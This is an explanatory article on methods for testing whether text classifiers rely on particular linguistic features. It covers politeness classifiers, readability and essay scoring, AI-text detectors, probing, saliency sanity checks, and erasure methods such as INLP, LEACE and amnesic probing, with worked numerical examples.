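A feature-based classifier that labels a request polite whenever it contains gratitude classifies 80 of 100 requests correctly. A network that has learned to use only greetings also gets 80 right. A third classifier that uses both cues can't do better, because requests with just one of the cues are polite half the time. Since all three score 80%, a researcher might conclude that the network has learned the Gratitude feature, even though it doesn't use gratitude at all.

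Comparing the errors item by item shows the difference. Each classifier gets 20 requests wrong, but they share only 10 of these errors. If both used the same feature, they would share all 20. If their errors were unrelated, they would share about four. McNemar's test would not detect this difference, because each classifier is right in 10 of the 20 disagreements.

Some real texts are ambiguous or mislabeled, and nearly every classifier gets them wrong, which complicates the count of shared errors. A useful benchmark is the number of errors shared by two copies of the network trained from different random starts. If the copies share 16 of their 20 errors, and the network shares only 10 with the feature-based classifier, the network is probably relying on something other than that classifier's features.

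A large overlap is weaker evidence, because the test set may contain few texts in which the cues conflict. The researcher can look for such texts. In the example, ten requests contain gratitude without a greeting, and the network classifies all of them as impolite.

### Readability and essay scoring

Researchers who predict how difficult a text is to read were early users of classifiers that combine hand-crafted linguistic features with features from a neural network. Deutsch and colleagues in 2020 and Lee and colleagues in 2021 merged the two sets of features and passed them to a final classifier, according to *A Unified Neural Network Model for Readability Assessment with Feature Projection* (2022). In *Learning Syntactic Dense Embedding with Correlation Graph for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2021), Qiu, Chen and colleagues tested a combination on six datasets and reported significantly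 better results than with BERT alone.

*Automatic Readability Assessment of German Sentences with Transformer Ensembles* (2022) reports that traditional features "slightly increased" performance but doesn't give the figures.

Combined systems also did well at scoring essays. Uto, Xie and Ueno (2020) write in *Neural Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Handcrafted Features* that these systems had reached the best accuracy of the time. The combined system in *Automated Essay Scoring based on Two-Stage Learning* (2019) beat every baseline on five of eight essay topics. It led both feature-based and purely neural scorers by a large margin once the researchers added adversarial essays meant to mislead a scorer.

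The networks in these comparisons evidently did not use some useful information, possibly because they had too few training examples. A hand-written detector for subordinate clauses supplies knowledge that a network must otherwise learn from labelled texts, so the benefit of added features should shrink as the training set grows.

To test this, a researcher would repeat the three-way comparison with training sets of increasing size. If the features add four points with 1,000 training texts and nothing with 50,000, the network can learn a substitute for them. If the four-point gain remains with 50,000, the network's input or design probably hides the information.

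Text length is a good candidate for information of that second kind. In *Analyzing Traditional and Neural Approaches to Multilingual Readability Assessment* (2026), the total number of characters was among the three most influential features of the feature-based models in all five languages. A CNN with max pooling can barely detect length. Repeating a paragraph adds almost no new windows to the text, so the highest filter outputs hardly change. Adding length as a feature could therefore help such a network however much training data it had, but the gain would not be evidence about subtler linguistic features.

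### Features and networks for detecting AI-generated text

Many recent comparisons involve programs that try to tell AI-generated text from human writing. These comparisons often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a program scores a randomly chosen AI-generated text higher than a randomly chosen human one. On a scale of 0 to 100, guessing gives 50 and perfect separation gives 100.

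Suppose a detector gives two AI-generated texts scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and two human texts 0.6 and 0.1. If each AI-generated text is paired with each human text, the AI-generated text scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. If all the scores fall by half, the AUROC stays at 75%, but a cut-off of 0.5 now classifies every text as human. AUROC therefore measures how well the scores separate the two groups, while accuracy and F1 also depend on the cut-off.

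*SV-Detect* (Vishnyakov and Gaintseva, 2026) compares a detector built on a language model's hidden layers with a logistic regression on counts of simple text patterns. These patterns include long dashes, bold type, "Moreover" and "utilizing", and casual words such as "kinda".

SV-Detect runs each text through GPT-Neo, a language model whose 2.7 billion parameters stay frozen, and averages the word representations in each layer. For each layer, a logistic regression has already found a direction that separates AI-generated from human training texts, much as a linear probe would. The detector measures how closely the new text's average aligns with that direction, and a second logistic regression combines the results from all layers.

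| Test texts | AUROC of the pattern bank | AUROC of SV-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE, generated by AI | 75.6–77.0 | 99.1 |
| MIRAGE, human text polished by AI | 80.7–81.7 | 95.0–95.1 |
| MIRAGE, human text rewritten by AI | 75.9–76.4 | 94.2–95.0 |
| DetectRL, four ways of generating or disguising text | 87.8–90.7 | almost 100 |

The gap is 13 to 24 points on MIRAGE and 9 to 12 on DetectRL, two public collections of test texts. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva interpret this gap as signal in the hidden representations that the pattern bank can't recover.

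That is correct for this bank of features, but other hand-crafted features might capture the extra signal. The bank leaves out obvious ones, such as vocabulary diversity, sentence length and the mix of parts of speech.

Those omissions seem to matter. In *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) computed 284 linguistic features for texts from ten domains, such as news and stories, and from 30 language models. A linear classifier using only these features reached an AUROC of 96.9. When they removed the three measures of lexical richness (how varied a text's vocabulary is), its macro-F1 fell from 83.2 to 68.9. Removing any other group of features lowered it by at most 1.5 points. The texts differ from those in MIRAGE, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a feature bank that included lexical richness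 might well close part of the gap.

The MIRAGE figures also seem to come from an enhanced version of SV-Detect that learned separate directions for generated, polished and rewritten texts and was trained on additional data. The standard version scored 97.8 on generated texts, so using its score would make that gap slightly smaller.

Vishnyakov and Gaintseva also note that the bank's most heavily weighted patterns overlap with the words closest to the detector's directions. This is partly because they derived the bank from an analysis of those words. They don't report a classifier that combines the bank with the detector, so the gap doesn't show whether the detector already contains everything in the bank. On DetectRL, a combined classifier could hardly have shown this either, because the detector alone makes almost no errors.

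El Attar and colleagues trained other detectors on the same texts as their feature-based classifier. Longformer is a transformer for long texts, and FastText is a much simpler network that averages word vectors. The second pair of columns in this table covers four new text domains, with texts by GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Classifier | AUROC, familiar domains | Macro-F1 | AUROC, new domains | Macro-F1 |
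|---|---|---|---|---|
| 284 features | 96.9 | 83.2 | 88.3 | 81.1 |
| Longformer | 98.5 | 90.7 | 89.2 | 70.3 |
| FastText | 77.6 | 74.1 | 63.4 | 60.5 |

The features do far better than one network and slightly worse than the other on familiar domains. Whether features outperform networks therefore depends heavily on the choice of network.

On the new domains, the features beat Longformer by almost 11 points of macro-F1, but their AUROC is slightly lower. Longformer apparently still separates the two kinds of text about as well as the features do, but its cut-off doesn't suit the new texts. The macro-F1 gap is therefore not evidence that the features kept much more of their signal.

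### A comparison that includes the combination

In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) report results for a feature-based classifier, a neural classifier and the two combined. The feature-based classifier is a logistic regression on 14 features, including vocabulary diversity, sentence length and readability. The neural classifier is EditLens, which estimates how much an AI has edited a text. They used one version built on Llama and one built on RoBERTa, and combined classifiers by averaging their scores.

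| Classifier (AUROC) | Human or generated | Edited or generated | Human or edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 features | 97 | 98 | 80 |
| EditLens (Llama) | 100 | 85 | 97 |
| Features and EditLens (Llama) | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Both versions of EditLens | 100 | 80 | 98 |

Adding the features to EditLens raises its result from 85 to 99 at telling edited text from generated text. Adding the second version of EditLens instead lowers the result to 80, so the gain can't be a general benefit of averaging. The features contain information that EditLens's score lacks.

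It is less clear that EditLens had failed to learn it. EditLens reduces each text to one number for the extent of AI editing, and its hidden layers may encode distinctions that are lost in this number. Shan and colleagues also trained the feature-based classifier to separate edited from generated texts, but apparently used EditLens without further training. Training EditLens on the same pairs would make the test fairer.

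For telling human from edited text, the features and EditLens combined score 94, below the 97 that EditLens scores alone. Shan and colleagues say in their introduction that combining the two substantially improves performance in both settings, but here that is true only in comparison with the features alone.

The features may still be useful despite this drop, because a plain average gives a weak classifier as much influence as a strong one. A combination with weights learned from training data could rely almost entirely on EditLens and still use the features where they help. The third classifier in the design should therefore learn how to weight its inputs.

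### What transfer to a new domain adds

Classifiers with the same accuracy on one domain can differ on another. Suppose we test the two politeness classifiers from the example on a new site where greetings are equally common in polite and impolite requests, but gratitude is as informative as before. The classifier that relies on gratitude still scores 80%, while the network that relies on greetings drops to 50%.

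Vishnyakov and Gaintseva report a similar case with two neural detectors, SV-Detect and a fine-tuned RoBERTa. After training on scientific texts from arXiv, both had an F1 score of 100 on further arXiv texts, but on news articles SV-Detect scored 93.3 and RoBERTa 75.9. Some of this difference could come from the classification cut-offs, but it suggests that the two detectors used different signals to classify the arXiv texts. After training on creative writing, their scores on the same news articles were much closer, at 75.0 for SV-Detect and 72.7 for RoBERTa.

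Transfer can also change which hand-crafted features help. On familiar domains, El Attar and colleagues' classifier had a macro-F1 of 83.2 with all 284 features and 78.0 with only the three measures of lexical richness. On new domains, it had 81.1 with all the features and 89.4 with only those three.

El Attar and colleagues removed the feature groups in an order they had worked out on the same test texts, which may make the smaller sets look slightly better than they are. But lexical richness was also the most important group on familiar domains, so its selection doesn't depend on the new domains.

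Some features have a higher average in human text in one collection but a higher average in AI-generated text in another. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026) gives average feature values for two collections of human and AI-generated texts. PAN consists of essays, news and fiction, and COLING covers a wider range of mostly shorter texts.

| Average per text | PAN, human | PAN, AI | COLING, human | COLING, AI |
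|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discourse markers | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Modal verbs as a share of words | 0.015 | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.014 |
| Distinct words as a share of all words | 0.555 | 0.590 | 0.626 | 0.608 |
| Paragraphs | 26.4 | 17.9 | 7.1 | 3.8 |

Human writers use more discourse markers and modal verbs than AI in PAN but fewer in COLING. The difference in the share of distinct words also reverses, so not every measure of vocabulary diversity can be treated as universal. Human texts have more paragraphs than AI texts in both collections, but the typical counts differ greatly between the two. A rule that fits COLING, such as "fewer than five paragraphs means AI", would misclassify a typical AI-generated text in PAN as human.

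Pudasaini and colleagues trained four feature-based classifiers on each collection and tested them on both. Those trained on PAN had F1 scores of 95 to 97 on PAN and 67 to 77 on COLING. By their error counts, 6,280 of the 10,000 COLING test texts are AI-generated, so a program that called every text AI-generated would have an F1 score of about 77 on COLING, which none of the classifiers trained on PAN beat.

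The same counts cast doubt on the score for training and testing on COLING. The best classifier there had an F1 score of 80.25, which Pudasaini and colleagues say would place it seventh in the official competition. But the competition used macro-F1, which gives human and AI-generated texts equal weight. The classifier wrongly flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts as AI-generated, and its macro-F1 works out at about 61. The official baseline scored 73, according to the leaderboard that Vishnyakov and Gaintseva reproduce. So the classifier's poor performance on COLING itself explains at least part of the apparent failure to transfer.

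Their test on newer language models is more informative about which cues the classifiers use. The best PAN classifier missed 23% of the texts by GPT-5.2 and under 1% of those by Gemini 3 Pro. The best COLING classifier missed 3% of the GPT-5.2 texts and 18% of the Gemini 3 Pro texts. If a classifier were simply more inclined to answer "AI", it would miss fewer texts from both models, so that inclination can't explain why each classifier has trouble with a different model. The two classifiers must be responding to different properties of the texts.

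A feature that indicates human writing in one dataset and AI writing in another could also help to test a neural classifier. If a network trained on PAN has learned that discourse markers indicate a human writer, it should make more errors on COLING when AI-generated texts have many discourse markers and when human texts have few. The researcher would look for this pattern among texts of similar length and topic, since a fall in overall accuracy could have many causes. Even then, the network may be responding to some other, unmeasured difference between texts with many discourse markers and the rest.

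## Testing whether a classifier uses a feature

Even if a probe finds a feature in a classifier, the classifier may not rely on it.

### Encoded but not needed

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task where a chosen property could not help, then probed for that property. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To test tense, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help to separate the three answers. They trained a comparison network on the same number of ordinary pairs.

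A probe then had to tell past from present tense in new sentences. Its test verbs differed from its training verbs, so it could not succeed by memorising words. The researchers did the same for singular and plural subjects and objects. These are the results for a network that reads each sentence in both directions and averages its internal states:

| Property | Probe accuracy, property varied in training | Probe accuracy, property constant in training |
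|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

The probes predicted all three properties with accuracy well above the 50% expected from guessing, and accuracy was almost the same whether or not the property could help with the task.

Much of this information came from the pre-trained word vectors. When the researchers trained this kind of network on the full dataset, the probe for tense reached 82.5% with GloVe vectors and 61.4% with random starting vectors. The politeness CNN also started from pre-trained vectors, so a probe might find Gratitude in the network even if the network didn't use that feature.

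In another experiment, the network only had to compare the first letters of two strings. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random, and a probe could still detect the letter with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this useless information.

Some researchers infer that a classifier uses a feature when the neurons matched to that feature also correlate with the class. In *Deep Neural Model Inspection and Comparison via Functional Neuron Pathways*, Fiacco, Choudhary and Rosé grouped neurons with PCA, matched the groups to linguistic features through the weights of linear probes, and correlated each group's activity with the class of each example. But in a politeness classifier, a feature that can be read from the neurons and is common in polite requests will correlate with the class whether or not the network uses it.

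### How far to trust saliency maps and top examples

Saliency maps come closer to testing whether a classifier uses a feature, because they show how its output responds to small changes in each word's vector. But some kinds of saliency map look convincing even though they hardly depend on what the network has learned.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposes testing whether saliency maps depend on training by replacing the trained weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and comparing the maps before and after. If the maps barely change, they provide little information about training. A related test compares the maps with those from a network trained on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports that two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, were insensitive to both the weights and the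 training data in these tests.

Both methods alter the gradients during backpropagation. Aubakirova and Bansal used plain gradients, so that criticism doesn't apply to their maps. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), the methods that left the gradients unaltered were all sensitive to random weights, at least for images.

Results also depend on the test data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that each contained a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Plain and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, so the test gave no reason to prefer either method. A text version could include a greeting and a thank-you in every request and make the label depend on only one.

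A saliency map that passes these tests depends on the model's weights, but removing a highlighted word may still barely change the output. Suppose a request contains "thanks for the" and later "thanks for your", and a filter outputs 3 for one window and 2.9 for the other. Max pooling keeps only the 3, so all of the filter's saliency falls on the words in that window. Deleting those words would lower the filter's pooled output only to 2.9.

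Top-activating examples show only the upper end of a filter's range. The twenty requests with the highest output may all contain "thanks for", while hundreds of others produce fairly high outputs for different reasons, and the final layer uses those outputs too. Comparing the filter's output on all requests that express gratitude with its output on all those that don't would help. The blind comparison suggested earlier for plots would also work for clusters from trained, untrained and shuffled-label networks. If the untrained network's clusters contain as many politeness strategies as the trained network's, training on politeness doesn't explain the themes.

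### The same methods applied to dementia

*Detecting Linguistic Characteristics of Alzheimer's Dementia by Interpreting Neural Models* (Karlekar, Niu and Bansal, 2018) used activation clusters and saliency maps on transcripts of interviews with Alzheimer's patients and a control group. Its best network labelled 84.9% of utterances correctly from the words alone. Adding part-of-speech tags raised this to 91.1%.

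The clusters recovered three known markers of the disease: short answers in bursts ("okay", "yes"), repeated requests for clarification ("Did I say facts?") and utterances that start with an interjection such as "oh" or "well". In a saliency map of one patient's utterance, "uh", "um" and an opening "and" stood out.

These matches are plausible, but an untrained network might also group one-word answers together, or questions that begin with "Did I". Karlekar and colleagues don't report a comparison with an untrained network. They also looked for grammatical patterns by listing the four most common parts of speech in each cluster. For a picture-description task, adjectives made the list for the patients' cluster, at 5%, but not for the control clusters. However, the fourth most common part of speech in the control clusters accounted for 5%, 9% and 10% of the words, so adjectives could have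 been just as common there without making the list.

They also read too much into one saliency map. Because "uh" had low saliency in a control speaker's utterance, they conclude that control speakers use fewer filler words. The map shows only how the output responds to that one "uh". Counting filler words in the transcripts would test that conclusion directly.

The study counts every utterance by a patient as a sign of Alzheimer's, even if it sounds unaffected. In a sample of control utterances that the network misclassified, 36.3% were short phrases such as "okay". The other 63.7%, such as "she's drying dishes", could have come from either group. The network also misclassified a patient's utterance that contained repeated "um"s. Karlekar and colleagues attribute this error to the utterance's length and its many determiners (words like "the"). They could have tested this explanation by shortening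 the utterance or deleting some determiners.

### Changing only the feature

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, ran an edited-input test of this sort on artificial sentences. Their classifier had to detect number words such as "fifteen", and they made the sentences with number words longer, so that length became a misleading cue. They could then change only a sentence's length and measure how much the predicted probability changed.

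Real requests are harder to edit. The word "please" is a good test case because its human score is 0.49 inside a sentence and −0.30 at the start. The design below is a proposal, not a published experiment, and uses three versions of each request. The last column gives the output of the example filter that responds to "could you please".

| Version | Text | Filter output |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Could you please say more | 3 |
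| "Please" moved | Please could you say more | 1 |
| "Please" deleted | Could you say more | 1 |

Moving "please" to the start lowers the filter's output from 3 to 1, and deleting the word has the same effect. The filter therefore responds to "please" after "could you" but doesn't penalise it as impolite at the start. A network that had learned both strategies should rate the original highest, the version without "please" lower, and the moved version lowest.

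Moving any word changes the windows that the filters cover, so the design also needs a control edit. One could turn "Could you also say more" into "Also could you say more", then calculate

effect = average change from moving "please" − average change from moving "also"

The best scale for measuring changes is log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the predicted probability of "polite", because the same difference in probability can mean more near 0 or 1, where there is little room to move. A fall in probability from 0.98 to 0.95 lowers the log-odds by 0.95, while a fall from 0.50 to 0.47 lowers them by only 0.12. If moving "please" lowers the log-odds by 0.9 on average and moving "also" lowers them by 0.3, the effect is the difference, −0.6.

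We can't use the human scores to work out how large the effect should be, because they come from different requests. An opening "please" usually introduces a command, but "Please could you say more" isn't a command. People might find it perfectly polite, so new raters would have to score the edited requests too.

An edit can easily change more than the intended feature. Turning "Could you please say more?" into the natural command "Please say more" also deletes "could you", which is itself a politeness strategy. Moving "please" puts "you" next to "say" and may produce a word order that was rare in training, where the network's output is less predictable. Deleting "please" shortens the request. A researcher could run the 2013 detectors on every version and discard the requests in which another listed strategy has changed. For Gratitude, replacing "Thanks for the fix" with "I saw the fix" would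 keep the length and the corpus's two-sentence format.

### Erasing a feature from the representation

Some features have no clean edit. Researchers can instead change the numbers inside the network to remove the feature.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It starts by training a linear probe for the feature. If the probe has weights **w**, INLP replaces each representation **h** with

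**h** − ((**w** · **h**) / (**w** · **w**)) **w**

This removes everything that lies in the probe's direction, so **w** no longer distinguishes any texts. INLP then trains another probe on what is left, removes its direction too, and repeats until no linear probe does better than guessing.

*LEACE* (2023) gives a method that needs only one step. It proves that linear probes can't improve on a constant guess exactly when texts with and without the feature have the same average representation. "Improve" here refers to the logistic loss and similar measures. The method makes the averages equal with the smallest possible average squared change among linear transformations that may also add a constant. For a feature that is either present or absent, the formula becomes

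**h** − **d** × (**d**ᵀ**S**⁻¹(**h** − **m**)) / (**d**ᵀ**S**⁻¹**d**)

where **d** is the difference between the two averages, **m** is the overall average and **S** is the covariance matrix.

The 100 requests from the accuracy example, in which gratitude and greetings often occur together, show how the methods differ. Suppose a network represents each request with two numbers. The first is 1 if the request contains gratitude and −1 if not, and the second encodes greetings the same way.

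| The request contains | Requests | Before | INLP, step 1 | INLP, step 2 | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude and a greeting | 40 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0.4) |
| Gratitude only | 10 | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, −1.6) |
| A greeting only | 10 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1.6) |
| Neither | 40 | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, −0.4) |

The first INLP probe has weights (1, 0), so step 1 removes only the gratitude number. But greetings still predict gratitude correctly for 80 of the 100 requests, so INLP continues and removes the greeting number too.

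Requests with gratitude average (1, 0.6) before erasure, and those without it average (−1, −0.6). In this example, LEACE subtracts (1, 0.6) from each request with gratitude and adds it to each request without, so both groups average zero.

A simple rule can still recognise gratitude when the averages are equal. After LEACE, the rule "gratitude if the second number is positive" is still right for 80 of the 100 requests. This is possible because the proof concerns loss rather than accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, which is 64% here, compared with 50% for a useless score.

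Non-linear probes may also recover what linear ones can't. Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to remove gender associations from GloVe vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. This would matter less for a feature erased from the politeness CNN's 225 pooled numbers, because only a linear layer follows them. If the feature were erased from the word vectors instead, the filters and max pooling might still recover it, because they are non-linear.

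### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests whether BERT uses grammatical information to predict words. It uses INLP to erase a property from BERT's final representations, then measures how often BERT still predicts the right word.

Any damage to a representation can lower accuracy, so the study included two controls. One removed as many random directions as had been removed to erase the property. The other gave the network the correct value of the erased property and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the drop.

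Without any erasure, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly. It could see the words in this version of the test.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, property given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 12.3% | 7.1% | 73.8% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 56.5% | 12.3% | 92.7% |
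| Basic part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 89.7% | 61.9% | 97.3% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 92.6% | 83.1% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 93.9% | 94.3% | 96.9% |

The most convincing of the large effects is for basic part of speech. Erasing it lowered the score by 32 points, while erasing random directions lowered it by fewer than five. The evidence for grammatical relations is much weaker, because INLP removed 738 of the 768 directions, and removing that many at random lowered the score almost as much.

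Probes identified phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, but erasing the boundary information did not hurt BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used this information in an earlier layer. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the effect of erasure (0.09), though six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated.

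When BERT had to predict hidden words, the overall pattern was similar, but the effect depended heavily on the type of word. Erasing basic part-of-speech information lowered accuracy from 78% to 4% for conjunctions such as "and", but only from 43% to 34% for nouns.

### Objections to erasure, and replies

Kumar and colleagues argue that amnesic probing can make a classifier appear to use a feature that it doesn't use. They prove that, under certain conditions, a probe for a feature will also rely on correlated features, even when the feature alone is enough for perfect predictions. Erasing the probe's direction then damages those correlated features.

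To test this in practice, they trained classifiers only on examples with the same value of a concept, so the classifiers had no reason to use it and erasing it should have had no effect. On the artificial sentences, INLP eventually reduced accuracy to 50%, the level of guessing. On three real datasets, accuracy also fell to the level of guessing or below 60% when the concept was correlated with the task. Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem, and in one case the classifier depended on sentence length more than it had before the erasure.

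In the gratitude example, INLP's second step deletes the greetings, so a network that uses only greetings drops from 80% to 50% accuracy, even though it never used gratitude.

One reply is to use a more precise method, such as mean projection, which removes the directions in which the class averages differ. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), a single mean projection was about as effective against linear classifiers as 35 steps of INLP, and it changed the rest of the space less. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the BERT experiment with INLP, mean projection and LEACE. Word accuracy was again 94% before erasure.

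| Property erased | INLP | As many random directions as INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 86.8% |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 71.0% |
| Basic part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 90.2% |

For two of the three properties, removing random directions did more damage than INLP, so the INLP results give no evidence that BERT used those two properties. Mean projection and LEACE removed far fewer directions, and removing the same number at random left accuracy at about 94%. Restoring the property raised accuracy to about 97% with either method.

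The drop in accuracy after removing these properties supports the claim that BERT uses them, but the size of the drop depends on the removal method. For basic part of speech, accuracy fell by 32 points in the original experiment, 21 in the INLP replication, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE.

Even LEACE can disrupt more than its target. *LEACE* describes an experiment that erased part of speech at every layer of several language models. For a version of Pythia with 12 billion parameters, the prediction error rose from 0.62 to 3.20 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions raised it only to 0.63. The error after erasure was higher than the 2.66 of a model that uses only word frequencies. A model that had lost only part of speech could still use topic and other context, so the erasure must have done further damage.

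More precise methods don't solve the problem of correlated features either. In the gratitude example, LEACE lowers the greetings-only network's output from 1 to 0.4 for requests with both cues and raises it from 1 to 1.6 for those with only a greeting. The network's accuracy stays at 80%, but its average logistic loss rises from 0.51 to 0.65, close to the 0.69 expected from guessing. Someone who looked only at the loss would wrongly conclude that the network used gratitude. The random-direction control wouldn't reveal the mistake, because a few random directions in a large representation are unlikely to capture much of the greeting cue.

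One could erase the feature separately within each class. Ravfogel and colleagues do something similar by training each INLP probe on examples with a single label, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* considers a constraint within each class. Erasing within classes stops politeness from being the correlated feature, but gratitude can still be correlated with greetings. In the example, 35 of the 40 polite requests with gratitude also contain a greeting, compared with five of the ten without gratitude.

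Another reply is to change a property instead of removing it. In Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, the test was whether BERT chooses "lock" or "locks" after "the boy with the keys". The researchers either removed the information that the subject is singular or changed it to plural. Separate probes measured completeness, meaning how fully the targeted property changed, and selectivity, meaning how well other properties stayed the same. Reliability combines the two:

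2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

An intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 has a reliability of only 0.45.

No method was reliable in every layer, but changing the property was far more reliable than removing it. Canby and colleagues conclude that the most serious objections mostly apply to removal. They tested the removal methods INLP and RLACE, but not LEACE or mean projection.

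They also say that earlier critics had tested only whether a model could be retrained to use a removed property, but Kumar and colleagues kept the classifier frozen in their main INLP experiments. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that more powerful interventions may change the target more completely but also do more unintended damage.

### Results that would justify the claim

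Erasure could be more selective if the researcher fit LEACE on pairs of requests edited to differ only in whether they contain gratitude. Greetings would then be equally common in requests with and without gratitude, so LEACE would not remove them. In the example, it would turn (1, 1) into (0, 1), and the greetings-only network would give the same outputs as before. This is also a proposal, and it works only if the edits change nothing except the gratitude.

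If the following results held across several training runs, it would be reasonable to say that a politeness classifier uses the Gratitude feature:

1. A probe reads Gratitude from the pooled numbers more easily than it reads random lists of equally common words.
2. Removing gratitude from requests makes the output less polite, and adding it makes the output more polite, both by more than control edits do. This holds for several wordings, including "appreciate" and "grateful".
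3. After erasure fitted only on edits with "thanks", adding "appreciate" has little effect either, while adding "hi" or "could you" still has its usual effect.

The last test needs different wordings from the pairs used for fitting, because a linear final layer guarantees that the average effect disappears on those pairs. If the effect of "appreciate" remains, the network may treat the two words separately. If the effect of "hi" also disappears, the network may represent politeness in general rather than Gratitude.

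The second result alone still shows that the classifier's output responds to expressions of gratitude, which is enough for many practical purposes. If a probe can decode Gratitude but careful edits have no effect, the network encodes the feature without using it for those requests.
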